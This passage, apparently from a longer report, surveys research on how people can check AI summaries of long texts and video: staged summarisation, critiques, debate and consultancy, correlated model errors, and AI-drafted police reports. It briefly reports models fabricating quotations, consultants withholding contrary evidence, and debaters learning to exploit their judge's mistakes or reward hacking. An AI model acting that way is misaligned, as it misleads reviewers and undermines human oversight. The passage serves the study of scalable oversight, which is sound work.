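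The book experiment is a simplified version. A fixed program split the task, so neither a person nor a model had to learn how to split it. The researchers started training on the smallest tasks instead of the whole tree. They also never trained a model to summarise a whole book directly, which would have required one that could take in the entire text.

The other proposal is *recursive reward modelling*, in which AI assistants help a person evaluate a more capable AI system, and people train the assistants in the same way on easier tasks. The thought experiment about judging a fantasy novel with the help of an AI-written plot summary comes from this proposal. In the book experiment, the lower-level summaries do the assistants' job, because they let a labeller judge a summary of a long section without reading the section itself.

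Both proposals depend on tasks splitting into parts that people can judge separately. Books only partly meet this condition. An assistant can summarise a chapter well and still leave out something that a person at a higher level will need, such as the early clue in a mystery. It would help if the person at the higher level could ask the assistant further questions or go back to the text, an option that Wu and colleagues discussed but didn't test. The problem is much smaller for a task such as finding every date in a report, where the parts are almost independent.

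### Merging summaries or updating one

A model can also keep a single summary and revise it after reading each new segment, a method called *incremental updating*. *BooookScore* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2023) compares this method with merging summaries level by level, using GPT-4 to summarise 100 recent books averaging 190,000 tokens.

In theory, updating should lose more information about the beginning of a book. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) points out that repeated merging in sequence can put an early segment through many rewrites, whereas merging pairs in a tree keeps the number low. With 200 segments, content from the first would go through 199 updates. If it had a 99% chance of surviving each one, it would have a 14% chance of surviving them all, compared with 96% for four levels of merging. In practice, a model can leave most of a summary unchanged when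 updating it, so the chance of surviving each update may be much higher than 99%.

Chang and colleagues had four annotators read the summaries without the books, mark every confusing passage and write a question about each. One summary said that a character conducted the wedding of his brother Malcolm to Cynthia, and the annotator asked how this was possible if Cynthia was their mother. The annotators later compared pairs of summaries of the same book. The study did not measure how much information from the books the summaries kept.

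| | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked | 353 | 840 |
| Sentences without errors | 89.4% | 82.1% |
| Preferred for level of detail | 11% | 83% |
| Preferred for structure | 59% | 35% |
| Preferred for logical consistency | 53% | 38% |
| Preferred overall | 54% | 44% |

Merging produced clearer summaries, and updating produced more detailed ones. The overall preference for merging is too small to mean much in a sample of 100 pairs. When the annotators checked each other's work, they agreed that about 80% of the marked passages were confusing. BooookScore automates the marking by having GPT-4 look for the same kinds of error, and annotators agreed with 78% of what it flagged.

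Updating a summary in fewer, larger steps made it much clearer. When Claude 2 updated its summary after every 2,048 tokens, 78.6% of sentences were free of errors, compared with 90.9% when it updated after every 88,000. For merging, segment size made almost no difference.

A test like this takes little time because nobody has to read the source, but it can't show whether a summary is true or complete. *A History of Burning* is a novel about several generations of a family, and Claude 2's summary, made from 88,000-token segments, left out the first generation's entire story. Someone who hadn't read the book wouldn't be confused by the omission. Confusing passages are still a good place for a reviewer to start a spot check. If a summary says that a mother married her son, for example, that is more likely to be the model's mistake than part of the plot.

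### Staged summaries compared with a single pass

Many models can now take in a whole novel, which makes it possible to compare staged summaries with ones written in a single pass. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, explain when each should do better. They express the quality of a staged result, as a share of the ideal, as a product:

ρ = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

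Here *ρ_task* is the share of quality that remains after splitting the source, assuming every other step is perfect. *ρ_agg* is the share that remains after an imperfect merge, and *ρ_model* is the share that remains after mistakes on the separate segments. If the three are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9, the result has about 81% of the ideal quality. A better model can improve the last two, but it can't recover the quality lost in splitting. A single pass avoids splitting and merging, but the length of the text may confuse the model.

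The researchers tested this on texts of 128,000 tokens. One task was to summarise English books. Another was to work out which character's name was missing from a script, which requires following relationships across the whole text. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| How the model received the text | Summary score (ROUGE) | Characters identified |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.19 | 18% |
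| Segments of 64,000 tokens | 0.21 | 17% |
| Segments of 8,000 tokens | 0.28 | 7% |
| Segments of 1,000 tokens | 0.16 | 4% |

Splitting the text into medium-sized segments helped with summaries but made it much harder to identify characters. For GPT-4o mini, the best segment sizes raised the summary ROUGE score only from 0.13 to 0.15. ROUGE measures only word overlap, so these scores provide little evidence about faithfulness. The loss on the character task suggests that splitting could also harm summaries of novels, which depend on who did what to whom.

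Summarising in stages seems to do more harm than good with shorter sources. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise sets of documents that averaged between 800 and 7,600 words. Merging and updating both produced less faithful summaries than a single plain prompt, according to an automatic checker. Updated summaries tended to be faithful to either the first document or the last. GPT-4o could easily process all of this text at once, so the extra steps mostly gave it more chances to make mistakes.

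Dividing the work differently can help even when the source fits in the model's context window. *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning* (2025) describes a model that first selects the important content and then writes a summary from it. On US government reports, this scored better than writing the summary directly, on both word overlap and an automatic faithfulness check. On meeting transcripts, the two approaches scored about the same.

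Comparisons that use famous books can be misleading because models may already know the books. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) reports that for some well-known books, models wrote better-scoring summaries from memory than from the full text. Staged summaries can also draw on memory. When Wu and colleagues renamed many characters in a Harry Potter book, their model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, a name the researchers had removed. Results for classic novels may therefore overstate how well a model would summarise a council's report.

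### Going back to the source

Since merging can't restore lost information, some newer methods let the model look at the source again. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) tested several versions of this on 194 recent books and 151 sets of US court documents. In one version, the model received the usual summaries at each merge, together with key sentences from the original text as evidence. In another, it received only the original sentences.

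The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B on books. The first column of scores combines how much of the AI summary is supported by an expert's summary with how much of the expert's summary it covers. AlignScore is one of the automatic faithfulness checkers that Mujahid and colleagues tested. The last column comes from a manual check of the claims about one novel.

| Method | Agreement with expert summary | AlignScore | Correct claims, one novel |
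|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 35.2 | 57.9 | 60.0% |
| Ordinary merging | 42.2 | 57.8 | 59.1% |
| Merging with source sentences as evidence | 45.6 | 58.5 | 72.7% |
| Merging source sentences only | 23.5 | 59.7 | 48.8% |

Adding source sentences to the summaries helped a little, but replacing the summaries with source sentences did a lot of harm. The model then tended to focus on casual dialogue and scene descriptions. AlignScore gave this version the highest score, although it had the fewest correct claims in the manual check, so a developer who relied on AlignScore would have chosen the worst method. But the manual check covered only one book, and the difference between 59.1% and 72.7% could reflect only a few claims.

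The comparison with a single pass also favours stages less than it appears to. Many of the books exceeded the model's limit of 128,000 tokens, so the researchers cut off the ends to fit them into the single pass.

Stronger evidence for returning to the source comes from tasks other than summarisation. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) had GPT-5 write small programs that sent pieces of the original text to another model and combined the results. In one test, the answer depended on nearly every line of a 131,000-token input, much as a claim about what most residents want depends on nearly every consultation response. GPT-5 scored 44% when it read everything at once, 46% when a smaller model repeatedly summarised the text for it, and 56% with the programs. The test had only 50 questions, so these differences could be partly due to chance.

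A harder version required comparing pairs of entries in 32,000 tokens of text, far below GPT-5's limit. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 whether it read the text directly or relied on summaries, and 58 with the programs. A model can therefore fit a whole source within its limit and still be unable to use it for some tasks. However, *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) reports that on inputs shorter than 131,000 tokens, the programs often did worse than giving the model the text directly.

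Keeping source links when summaries are merged may matter more to a reviewer. *sui-1* (2026) describes a system that summarises each part of a long document with citations, then instructs the model to keep those citations when it combines the summaries. A reviewer can then go from a claim in the final summary to the original passage without reading the summaries in between. The link for the claim about the marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* would still lead to a passage that seems to support it, so the reviewer would have to read the rest of the chapter to check it.

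### Have long context windows made stages unnecessary?

Larger *context windows* (the amount of text a model can take in at once) have mostly removed the need for stages when writing summaries. A model whose window fits a whole novel can summarise it in one pass. In *FABLES*, the model that wrote the most faithful summaries was also the one that could read most of the books whole. Stages are still necessary for sources that exceed the window, and they may still help with very long sources that fit. Most of the direct comparisons used models from 2024, however, and current models probably need stages less often.

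Long context windows have changed supervision very little, because people don't read any faster than they did in 2021. When a model summarises a book in a single pass, the reviewer has only the book and a page of summary, with no intermediate summaries to check. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) argues that errors also accumulate in methods that don't split up a task, since one mistake in a long chain of reasoning can spoil the answer. With stages, a reviewer can at least find the step where the mistake happened.

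In a tree like the one Wu and colleagues used, a reviewer could trace a suspicious claim in the final summary back to the original passage by reading about 5,000 tokens, which takes around 15 minutes. Tracing upwards from the source is just as useful. The council officer could open a random segment of the bridge report, find the lorry restriction and follow it up the tree to see which step dropped it. If many restrictions disappeared at the same level, the developers would know which instructions to change.

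Checking each step works only if the final summary was built from the tree of intermediate summaries. A council could instead have a model write the summary in a single pass and produce a staged version separately for reviewers, who could compare the two. Any difference would be a good reason to check the source. Agreement would be weaker evidence, especially if the same model wrote both. The two versions might also omit the same pattern if its importance isn't clear from any single page.

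## Can other AI models help a person judge a summary?

A reviewer who has no time to search a long source can have another AI model search it, then check only what that model finds. In a *critique*, the model points out a flaw in the summary and cites the passage that shows it. This is especially useful for omissions. If a summary of a 300-page source leaves out a lorry restriction on page 212, a critique that cites the page saves the reviewer from searching the other 299. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite verdicts and quote the source to a judge who has not read it. Both methods have helped people in experiments, but most of these used questions about short stories, science or code, not summaries.

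### A dispute about lorries

Suppose a new version of the bridge summary includes the claim "Heavy lorries can use the bridge." Two models argue about it in front of the officer. A program marks a quotation as verified if its exact words appear in the report.

The model defending the claim quotes page 213, "lorries of any weight may cross". The program verifies the quotation, and the claim looks sound. The opposing model then quotes page 212: "Lorries over 7.5 tonnes must stay off the bridge until contractors replace the bearings." It also quotes the full sentence from page 213, "After this work, lorries of any weight may cross." The officer knows that the work hasn't started and rejects the claim after reading two sentences of the report.

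Without the opposing model, the officer would have seen only a genuine quotation that seemed to support the claim. The program can confirm that the quoted words are in the report, but not that they mean the same thing without the rest of the sentence. Showing the officer the whole sentence would have exposed this trick, but it would not help if the missing context were far away. If page 290 recorded that contractors had since replaced the bearings, the opposing model could win the debate by quoting page 212 completely and accurately, unless the other model found page 290.

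Current models still need a program to check their quotations for exact matches with the source. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of research papers and documented five cases in which GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.0 misquoted text or fabricated a quotation. In one case, the scientist objected that Gemini had compared sentences about different parts of a process, which a check for exact matches would not detect.

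### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues ran the main experiment on critiques of summaries, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise summaries of this kind. People then looked for flaws in summaries of passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight of the model's critiques.

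With the critiques, people found about 50% more flaws. To test whether these were real flaws, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted in each. These writers later judged what the reviewers had found.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| AI summaries in which reviewers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of AI summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
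| Planted flaws that reviewers found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws found per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The last row suggests that reviewers didn't blindly accept the model's critiques. But even with help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws. Most of the critiques pointed out missing content, which is encouraging, although many of the additional flaws were minor. The critiques didn't save reviewers any time. Reviewers could read the whole passage in about ten minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how well critiques work when the source is too long to read.

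Saunders and colleagues also found that the model seemed to detect flaws that its critiques left out. They compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries the model had written. In the first, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote a critique of each summary, and people judged how serious the flaws were. The first method chose better summaries, by about the same margin for small and large models.

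The model may have detected specific problems but failed to describe them, or it may have relied on clues such as writing style, which can indicate a careless writer without revealing any particular mistake. The gap was reversed on two of four artificial tasks, including addition. A reviewer can still use the gap by asking for both a score and a critique. If the score is low and the critique finds nothing, the summary is worth checking by hand.

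### Questioning an unreliable assistant

Reviewers can also question a model themselves. In the five-minute reading test by Bowman and colleagues, participants could consult a chatbot that had the whole story. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about long passages. Participants answered 49% correctly by themselves. The chatbot alone answered 59% to 67% correctly, depending on how the researchers prompted it, and participants with the chatbot reached 77%. Combining four participants' answers raised this to 86%, compared with about 94% for people with no time limit.

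Participants said the most reliable approach was to ask the chatbot for a quotation containing the answer and check it against the story. When the chatbot only paraphrased, they searched the story for distinctive terms it had mentioned, such as "radium gun". They found the chatbot less reliable on questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent things.

The combined answers reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 89 of the 100 questions, but only 88% of those answers were right. The results come from four people, because the researchers excluded a fifth who had scored 89% without help. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which reviewers of real summaries rarely do, so they could discover which approaches worked.

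*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that when a person questions a single model, debate researchers call this a *consultancy*. In experiments, the model acting as consultant usually has to argue for the wrong answer half of the time, to simulate an expert the judge can't trust.

### Debates about hidden stories

Debate researchers used QuALITY too, but they hid the stories from the judges completely. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people judge some debates between skilled human debaters and others between copies of GPT-4. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo and selected its most persuasive arguments. Judges chose between two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

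| Debaters or consultants | Judges | Correct with no help | Correct after consultancy | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

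Judges needed to see very little of the source. In debates between people, they saw 3.5% of the story on average, which would be about ten pages of a 300-page report.

The judges' mistakes show why an opponent helps. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in the consultancies that Khan and colleagues tested, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. The judge couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding contrary evidence or whether none existed, and the reader of a summary has the same problem. In debates, the most common cause of a wrong verdict (67%) was that the debater with the correct answer chose poor quotations. In 26% of wrong verdicts, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, as sweeping claims about a long book also are.

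Khan and colleagues also varied what the debaters could present to AI judges. The judges' accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, higher with arguments and verified quotations, and highest with quotations alone. Without quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was true. A reviewer with little time should therefore ask a helper for passages before explanations.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) qualifies these results. It found that AI judges were most accurate when they simply read the article themselves. Debate is therefore a poor substitute for the source when the judge is a model that can process all of it, but a person with no time to read the source doesn't have that option.

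Second, consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the researchers counted only the cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen, it was right on about 88% of the reading questions. Judges were then more accurate overall with a consultant than with a debate, because agreeing was usually correct. Debate helped them reject more of the wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones. Most claims in a good summary are true, so a reviewer who arranges a debate about every claim should expect the same trade-off.

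### Experiments with newer models

Debate has also helped people judge questions that didn't involve a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges chose the true statement from a pair 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Judges' accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one answer.

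Even so, 57.6% is only a little better than guessing. One likely reason is that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic, whereas people have no prior beliefs about a short story they haven't read. A council officer who already thinks the bridge is safe may be harder to correct than the QuALITY judges were.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

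*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when a critic helps an AI judge on programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked much less itself after reading the critic's opinion. These two factors plausibly explain the different results, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

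Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and one independent critique gave most of the benefit. If that also holds for summaries, a reviewer could usually skip the debate and ask for a critique. Arguing to win also may not be the best format, since *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that resolving disagreements cooperatively beat debate in 10 of 12 tests with weak AI judges.

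Developers could also use debates to train models. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that models trained with debate are less likely to exploit their judge's mistakes than models given standard training on AI feedback. They also cite an experiment from the same year in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

### Debating whether a summary is faithful

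In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) applied debate directly to summaries. They had noticed that a model that overlooks an error can often explain it correctly once told that the summary is unfaithful. Their method therefore assigns half of a group of AI evaluators the view that the summary is faithful and the other half the view that it isn't, regardless of what they would have concluded themselves. The evaluators compare the summary with the source and argue for several rounds. If they still disagree, other models decide by majority vote.

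This found more errors than asking a single model or using other groups of models. It also helped identify ambiguous summaries, which are faithful on one reasonable reading and unfaithful on another.

The evaluators all had the source, and AI models gave the final verdict, so the experiment did not test whether debate helps a person who hasn't read the source. It does suggest that telling a model "This summary contains an error; find it" may uncover more errors than asking whether the summary is correct. A model told this may also object to a good summary, so the reviewer should ask for a supporting source passage for every objection and read it.

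### Do the summariser and its critic share blind spots?

All of this help is less useful if the critic makes the same mistakes as the summariser. A critic that also mistakes a request for a dance for a marriage proposal will miss that error in the summary of *Pride and Prejudice*. In a debate, a model that believes the false claim may argue weakly against it, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that models are less persuasive when they argue against what they believe.

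Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, both models in a pair accepted about 13% of false claims. The correlation between their errors was 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors.

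To see what such a correlation costs, suppose two critics each miss a share *m* of the false claims in a summary, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If two critics each miss 20% of errors, both will miss 4% if their misses are independent, 8% if their misses have a correlation of 0.25, and 20% if they have identical blind spots. With a correlation of 0.25, the second critic still catches more than half of the errors the first one misses, but twice as many errors remain as there would be if the misses were independent.

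The overlap between models' errors may be worse for summaries. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* had two models judge the same ready-made claims, and it warns that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has written. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, one model wrote both the summaries and the critiques, and the critiques still helped people find more flaws. The experiment could not count the flaws that both the model and the people missed.

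Using several different models helps to a limited extent. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested how well models find errors inserted into scientific papers. GPT-5.5, the best single model, found 71.6% of the errors, and all the models together found 83.3%. The others caught about 41% of what GPT-5.5 missed, but no model found the remaining 16.7% of the errors. Each added model also brings its own false alarms. In the *LongNovel* tests, a majority vote of three models did no better than the best of the three on the longest sources.

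Human reviewers wrote 39% of all the comments on the scientific papers but 80% of those about a paper's novelty or overall argument, while the models wrote more about technical details. For summaries, shared judgements about importance could be harder to detect than shared misreadings, since two models may both treat the lorry restriction as a minor detail. The officer can reduce this risk by giving the critic information that the summariser didn't have, such as the fact that the council is about to decide which vehicles may cross. This should make the critic more likely to pick out page 212.

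The council can also measure how much a critic's blind spots overlap with the summariser's before relying on the critic. It can take old summaries in which people found the summariser's real mistakes by carefully reading the source, and count how many of those mistakes the critic finds. This is a better test than planting errors in good summaries, which would probably make the critic look too effective because planted errors don't come from the summariser's blind spots.

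## What changes when the source is hours of video or audio?

A reviewer checking a summary of a written report can read the same words the model received. With video, the model usually receives only a selection of still images, a transcript of the speech and sometimes the sound. An event can therefore be missing from the model's input, and a reviewer who checks the summary against the same images or transcript won't find it.

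### What reaches the model

Suppose the council points a camera at the bridge to see whether lorries obey the weight limit. A model summarises a two-hour recording from 512 evenly spaced still images, or *frames*. Two hours is 7,200 seconds, so the frames are about 14 seconds apart. If a lorry is in view for five seconds, the chance that a frame captures it is

time in view / gap between frames = 5 / 14.06 ≈ 36%

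Only an event that lasts at least 14 seconds is certain to appear in a frame. If three lorries cross at unrelated times, there is a 27% chance that no frame shows any of them. The model could then report that no lorries crossed, even though it interpreted every frame correctly. With 512 frames from an eight-hour recording, the chance of capturing each lorry falls to 9%.

A single frame may also not be enough to show what happened. A still image of a hand at a coat pocket doesn't reveal whether the person is putting something in or taking it out.

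Some models accept more frames than others. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, released in 2026, supports up to 400 seconds of video at one frame per second, according to *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026). To summarize two hours of footage at that rate, a developer would have to split it into 18 parts and combine the results, which carries the same risks as any staged summary.

A transcript preserves speech but drops the picture and most other sounds, such as breaking glass. The most important of these can change from one minute to the next. *TripleSumm* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music audition, where the words matter most while a judge gives a verdict, and the picture and sound matter more during a performance. The paper also notes that few summarising systems use sound.

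Other systems turn the frames into written descriptions and then summarise those. *Video Summarisation with Incident and Context Information using Generative AI* (2025) applies this method to a 29-second traffic video, with one description per second. The summary covers the types of vehicles, the heavy traffic, the trees and the buildings, and mentions a motorcycle accident only in its last sentence. The human-written caption for the same video is a single sentence that begins with the accident. The researchers counted the summary as a success because it included the accident, but a reader in a hurry might never reach it. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) lists a similar method among possible police uses of AI, in which a model describes body-camera frames and then rates their importance.

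Text descriptions of video can leave out a great deal. In *Minimal Clips, Maximum Salience*, Pennec, Liu and colleagues (2025) divided films into 20-second clips, about 354 per film. A small model described each clip, and a larger one used the descriptions to pick the 25 clips with the most important visual content. At best, the larger model found 14% of the clips that mattered. When it used the scene descriptions in the film's screenplay instead, it found 40%. That comparison favours the screenplay, because the researchers had also used it to decide which clips mattered.

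### Visual facts and spoken facts

A checker that compares a summary only with the transcript can't confirm or refute a claim about a lorry that nobody mentions. A test for omissions that takes its key facts from the transcript also can't detect when the summary leaves out something nobody said.

Pennec and colleagues avoid this by scoring visual and spoken content separately:

1. A model splits a human-written summary of the film into single facts.
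2. It looks for each fact in the screenplay. A fact from a scene description counts as visual, and one from the dialogue counts as spoken.
3. It checks which facts of each kind the AI summary conveys.

About a third of the facts in the human summaries were visual. The table shows the results for 200 films, which averaged two hours.

| What the summariser received | Visual facts conveyed | Spoken facts conveyed |
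|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 14% | 27% |
| Dialogue and the 6% of scene descriptions that mattered most | 33% | 36% |
| Full screenplay | 34% | 35% |

Without the scene descriptions, the summaries lost more than half of their visual facts. The rest remained because the dialogue implied them or the model had learned about the film in training. Adding back a small share of the descriptions restored nearly all the lost facts, so a summariser doesn't need to process every second in detail if the right moments can be identified first. But the researchers identified those moments with the help of the human summary, which a real summariser wouldn't have.

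Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the summaries, sorted the facts and judged the results, so its mistakes at one step could have carried over to the next. One of the researchers watched four of the films and chose the key clips. The automatic choices matched the researcher's fairly well, with an F1 of 0.87.

### Timestamps

For footage, a timestamp can serve as the source link. If a summary includes the claim "A lorry crosses at 1:14:05", the officer can watch the 20 seconds around that moment. Checking 25 such claims would take a little over eight minutes, compared with two hours for the whole recording. Some claims need a longer clip, because what happened just before can change their meaning. The claim "No lorries crossed" has no timestamp, so the officer can test it only by watching the whole recording or a random sample of it.

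Timestamps save time only if they point to the right moment. Apple researchers tested this in *LVSum* (Patel, Ozyildirim and colleagues, April 2026) on 72 videos, which were 10 to 55 minutes long and averaged 16. Up to ten people watched each video, marked the most important segments, described them and rated their importance. The segments could total at most 15% of the video. Models had to do the same from a transcript and 96 frames, which are ten seconds apart in an average video.

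The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare how people and models ranked the importance of each second. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| | Frames only | Transcript only | Both | Share of video selected, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.062 | 0.089 | 0.101 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.089 | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.046 | 0.073 | 0.064 | 56% |
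| People, compared with each other | – | – | 0.134 | 10% |

All three models did better with only the transcript than with only the frames, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 44% higher. Adding frames to the transcript helped two of the models and made the third worse. Using more than 64 frames made little difference. But nearly all the videos contained speech, and many were lectures or podcasts. A transcript would be worthless for video without speech, such as footage from a silent camera on a bridge.

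Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 75% of the human level of agreement, but people's own rankings agreed only slightly with each other, so the figure doesn't mean that the model found 75% of what mattered. Two of the models exceeded the length limit. Qwen3-VL-235B selected more than half of each video on average, which would save a reviewer little time.

Patel and colleagues found that models often identified an important event but gave an imprecise time, or described something that the clip didn't show. In one cartoon, a record hits a character's windscreen 21 seconds into the video and he crashes. Qwen3-VL-235B wrote that a different character, a dog called Courage, discovers the record at 1:20. A reviewer who opened the clip at 1:20 would see that the claim was wrong but still not know where the record came from.

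It is unclear how common such mistakes are. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro score, from 1 to 5, how well each description matched its clip. Human summaries scored 3.88 and randomly chosen segments scored 3.91, so the score evidently doesn't measure the match well. Gemini 2.5 Pro's own summaries scored highest, at 4.32, but it may have favoured them because it wrote them.

### Short clips go wrong too

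Sim, Eiger and Kohno examined 20 AI summaries of crash videos in September 2026 and found errors in them. The clips lasted about 25 seconds, so their length did not cause the errors.

In typical examples from car footage, AI summaries got the general scene right but the crucial event wrong. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026), one model described a busy street without mentioning the motorbike riding straight towards the camera. Another reported a cyclist where a pedestrian had stepped into the road. A third described a near-collision in the rain when a car had driven into the side of a tram. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) reports ratings of AI summaries of 120 video clips. Only 55% were free of factual errors, and 64% included everything legally relevant in the video.

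Police have a strong reason to want such summaries. In a year-long London trial cited by Mustafa and Husain, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of body-camera footage. One person watching 40 hours a week would need almost six years to finish. A researcher told Princeton Engineering that most footage of this kind goes unwatched unless something extreme happens.

Mustafa and Husain tested four AI systems on 27 published recordings from UK police cameras, 118 minutes in total. Each system had to list events of 16 types, such as handcuffing or Taser use, with start and end times. It also had to transcribe the speech and label each speaker as an officer, a member of the public or someone else.

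| System | Words wrong in transcript | Utterances without the correct speaker | Reported events without support in the footage | F1 for events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own system | 5.7% | 27.7% | 13.6% | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9% | 30.8% | 14.2% | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 12.5% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 0.52 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 13.7% | 47.6% | 29.5% | 0.50 |

The best system got about 94% of the words right but failed to identify the speaker of more than a quarter of the utterances. A checker that looked only at the words would approve a summary that attributes someone else's threat to a suspect. A reviewer has to listen to the recording, and perhaps watch it, to catch that error.

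Every system did worse on recordings longer than five minutes than on those shorter than two minutes, with the best system's F1 falling from 0.68 to 0.53. But the systems processed all the footage in two-minute pieces, so the drop may be due to harder material in the longer recordings rather than their length. Scores were lowest, between 0.38 and 0.50, on the three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, which are also situations where police conduct is likely to be in dispute.

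An AI judge decided whether the footage supported each event. It agreed with people on 96 of 100 events, but only 25 of the 100 lacked full support, and the judge wrongly passed one of them. With so few cases, its true rate of wrongly passing such events could be as high as about 20%. The recordings were also unusual, since most came from news outlets. The results are better evidence of which errors to look for than of how often the systems would make them in routine police work.

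### When the summary changes the reviewer's memory

Someone who was present, like a doctor who has examined a patient, can notice errors that a stranger would miss. But reading a false account can change what that person remembers.

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report, and its errors distorted their memory of the incident. The same team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), found that two safeguards, actively looking for errors in the report and watching the footage, each gave only partial protection.

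An earlier experiment found less reason for concern about summaries. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article and then either read an AI summary of it, discuss it with a chatbot or do neither. A misleading chatbot caused more false memories, but a misleading summary had no clear effect, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Participants also read the summary soon after the article, whereas Spearing and colleagues waited a day, and by then people may have been more willing to trust the report over their own memory.

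Both experiments began with text, but memories of video can change too. Discover describes research in which false police reports altered what people remembered of body-camera footage. Footage can also change an officer's own memory, so Upturn's *The Illusion of Accuracy* recommends limits on when officers may watch it. Its reasoning supports writing a report before watching the recording, and also suggests that an officer should write down the main events before reading an AI draft.

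### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Several companies sell software that drafts police reports. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, some products ask the officer questions, while the most ambitious work directly from body-camera recordings. These transcribe the audio and write a draft from the transcript, and some also analyse the video. The officer then checks, edits and signs the draft.

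Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official account of an incident, and that it can affect whether a court detains a suspect before trial and what plea bargain the suspect gets.

An officer who checks a draft made from audio has to look for omissions as well as false sentences. If a suspect silently dropped a bag, the draft will not mention it unless somebody spoke about it. The officer also has to check who said what, and whether a remark was a joke or a threat. Comparing the draft with the transcript would reveal few of these problems, so the officer needs to watch the relevant footage or rely on memory.

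The evidence so far doesn't show that the drafts save time. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, studied how police in Manchester, New Hampshire, used Draft One, a product from the police-equipment company Axon. Timestamps showed that officers with the software took as long to file reports as those without it. According to Techdirt, they spent the time removing irrelevant details, correcting mistakes and adding important facts that the draft had missed. This is partly good news for supervision, because it suggests that the officers were reviewing the drafts. Large time savings might mean that officers were signing drafts without checking them.

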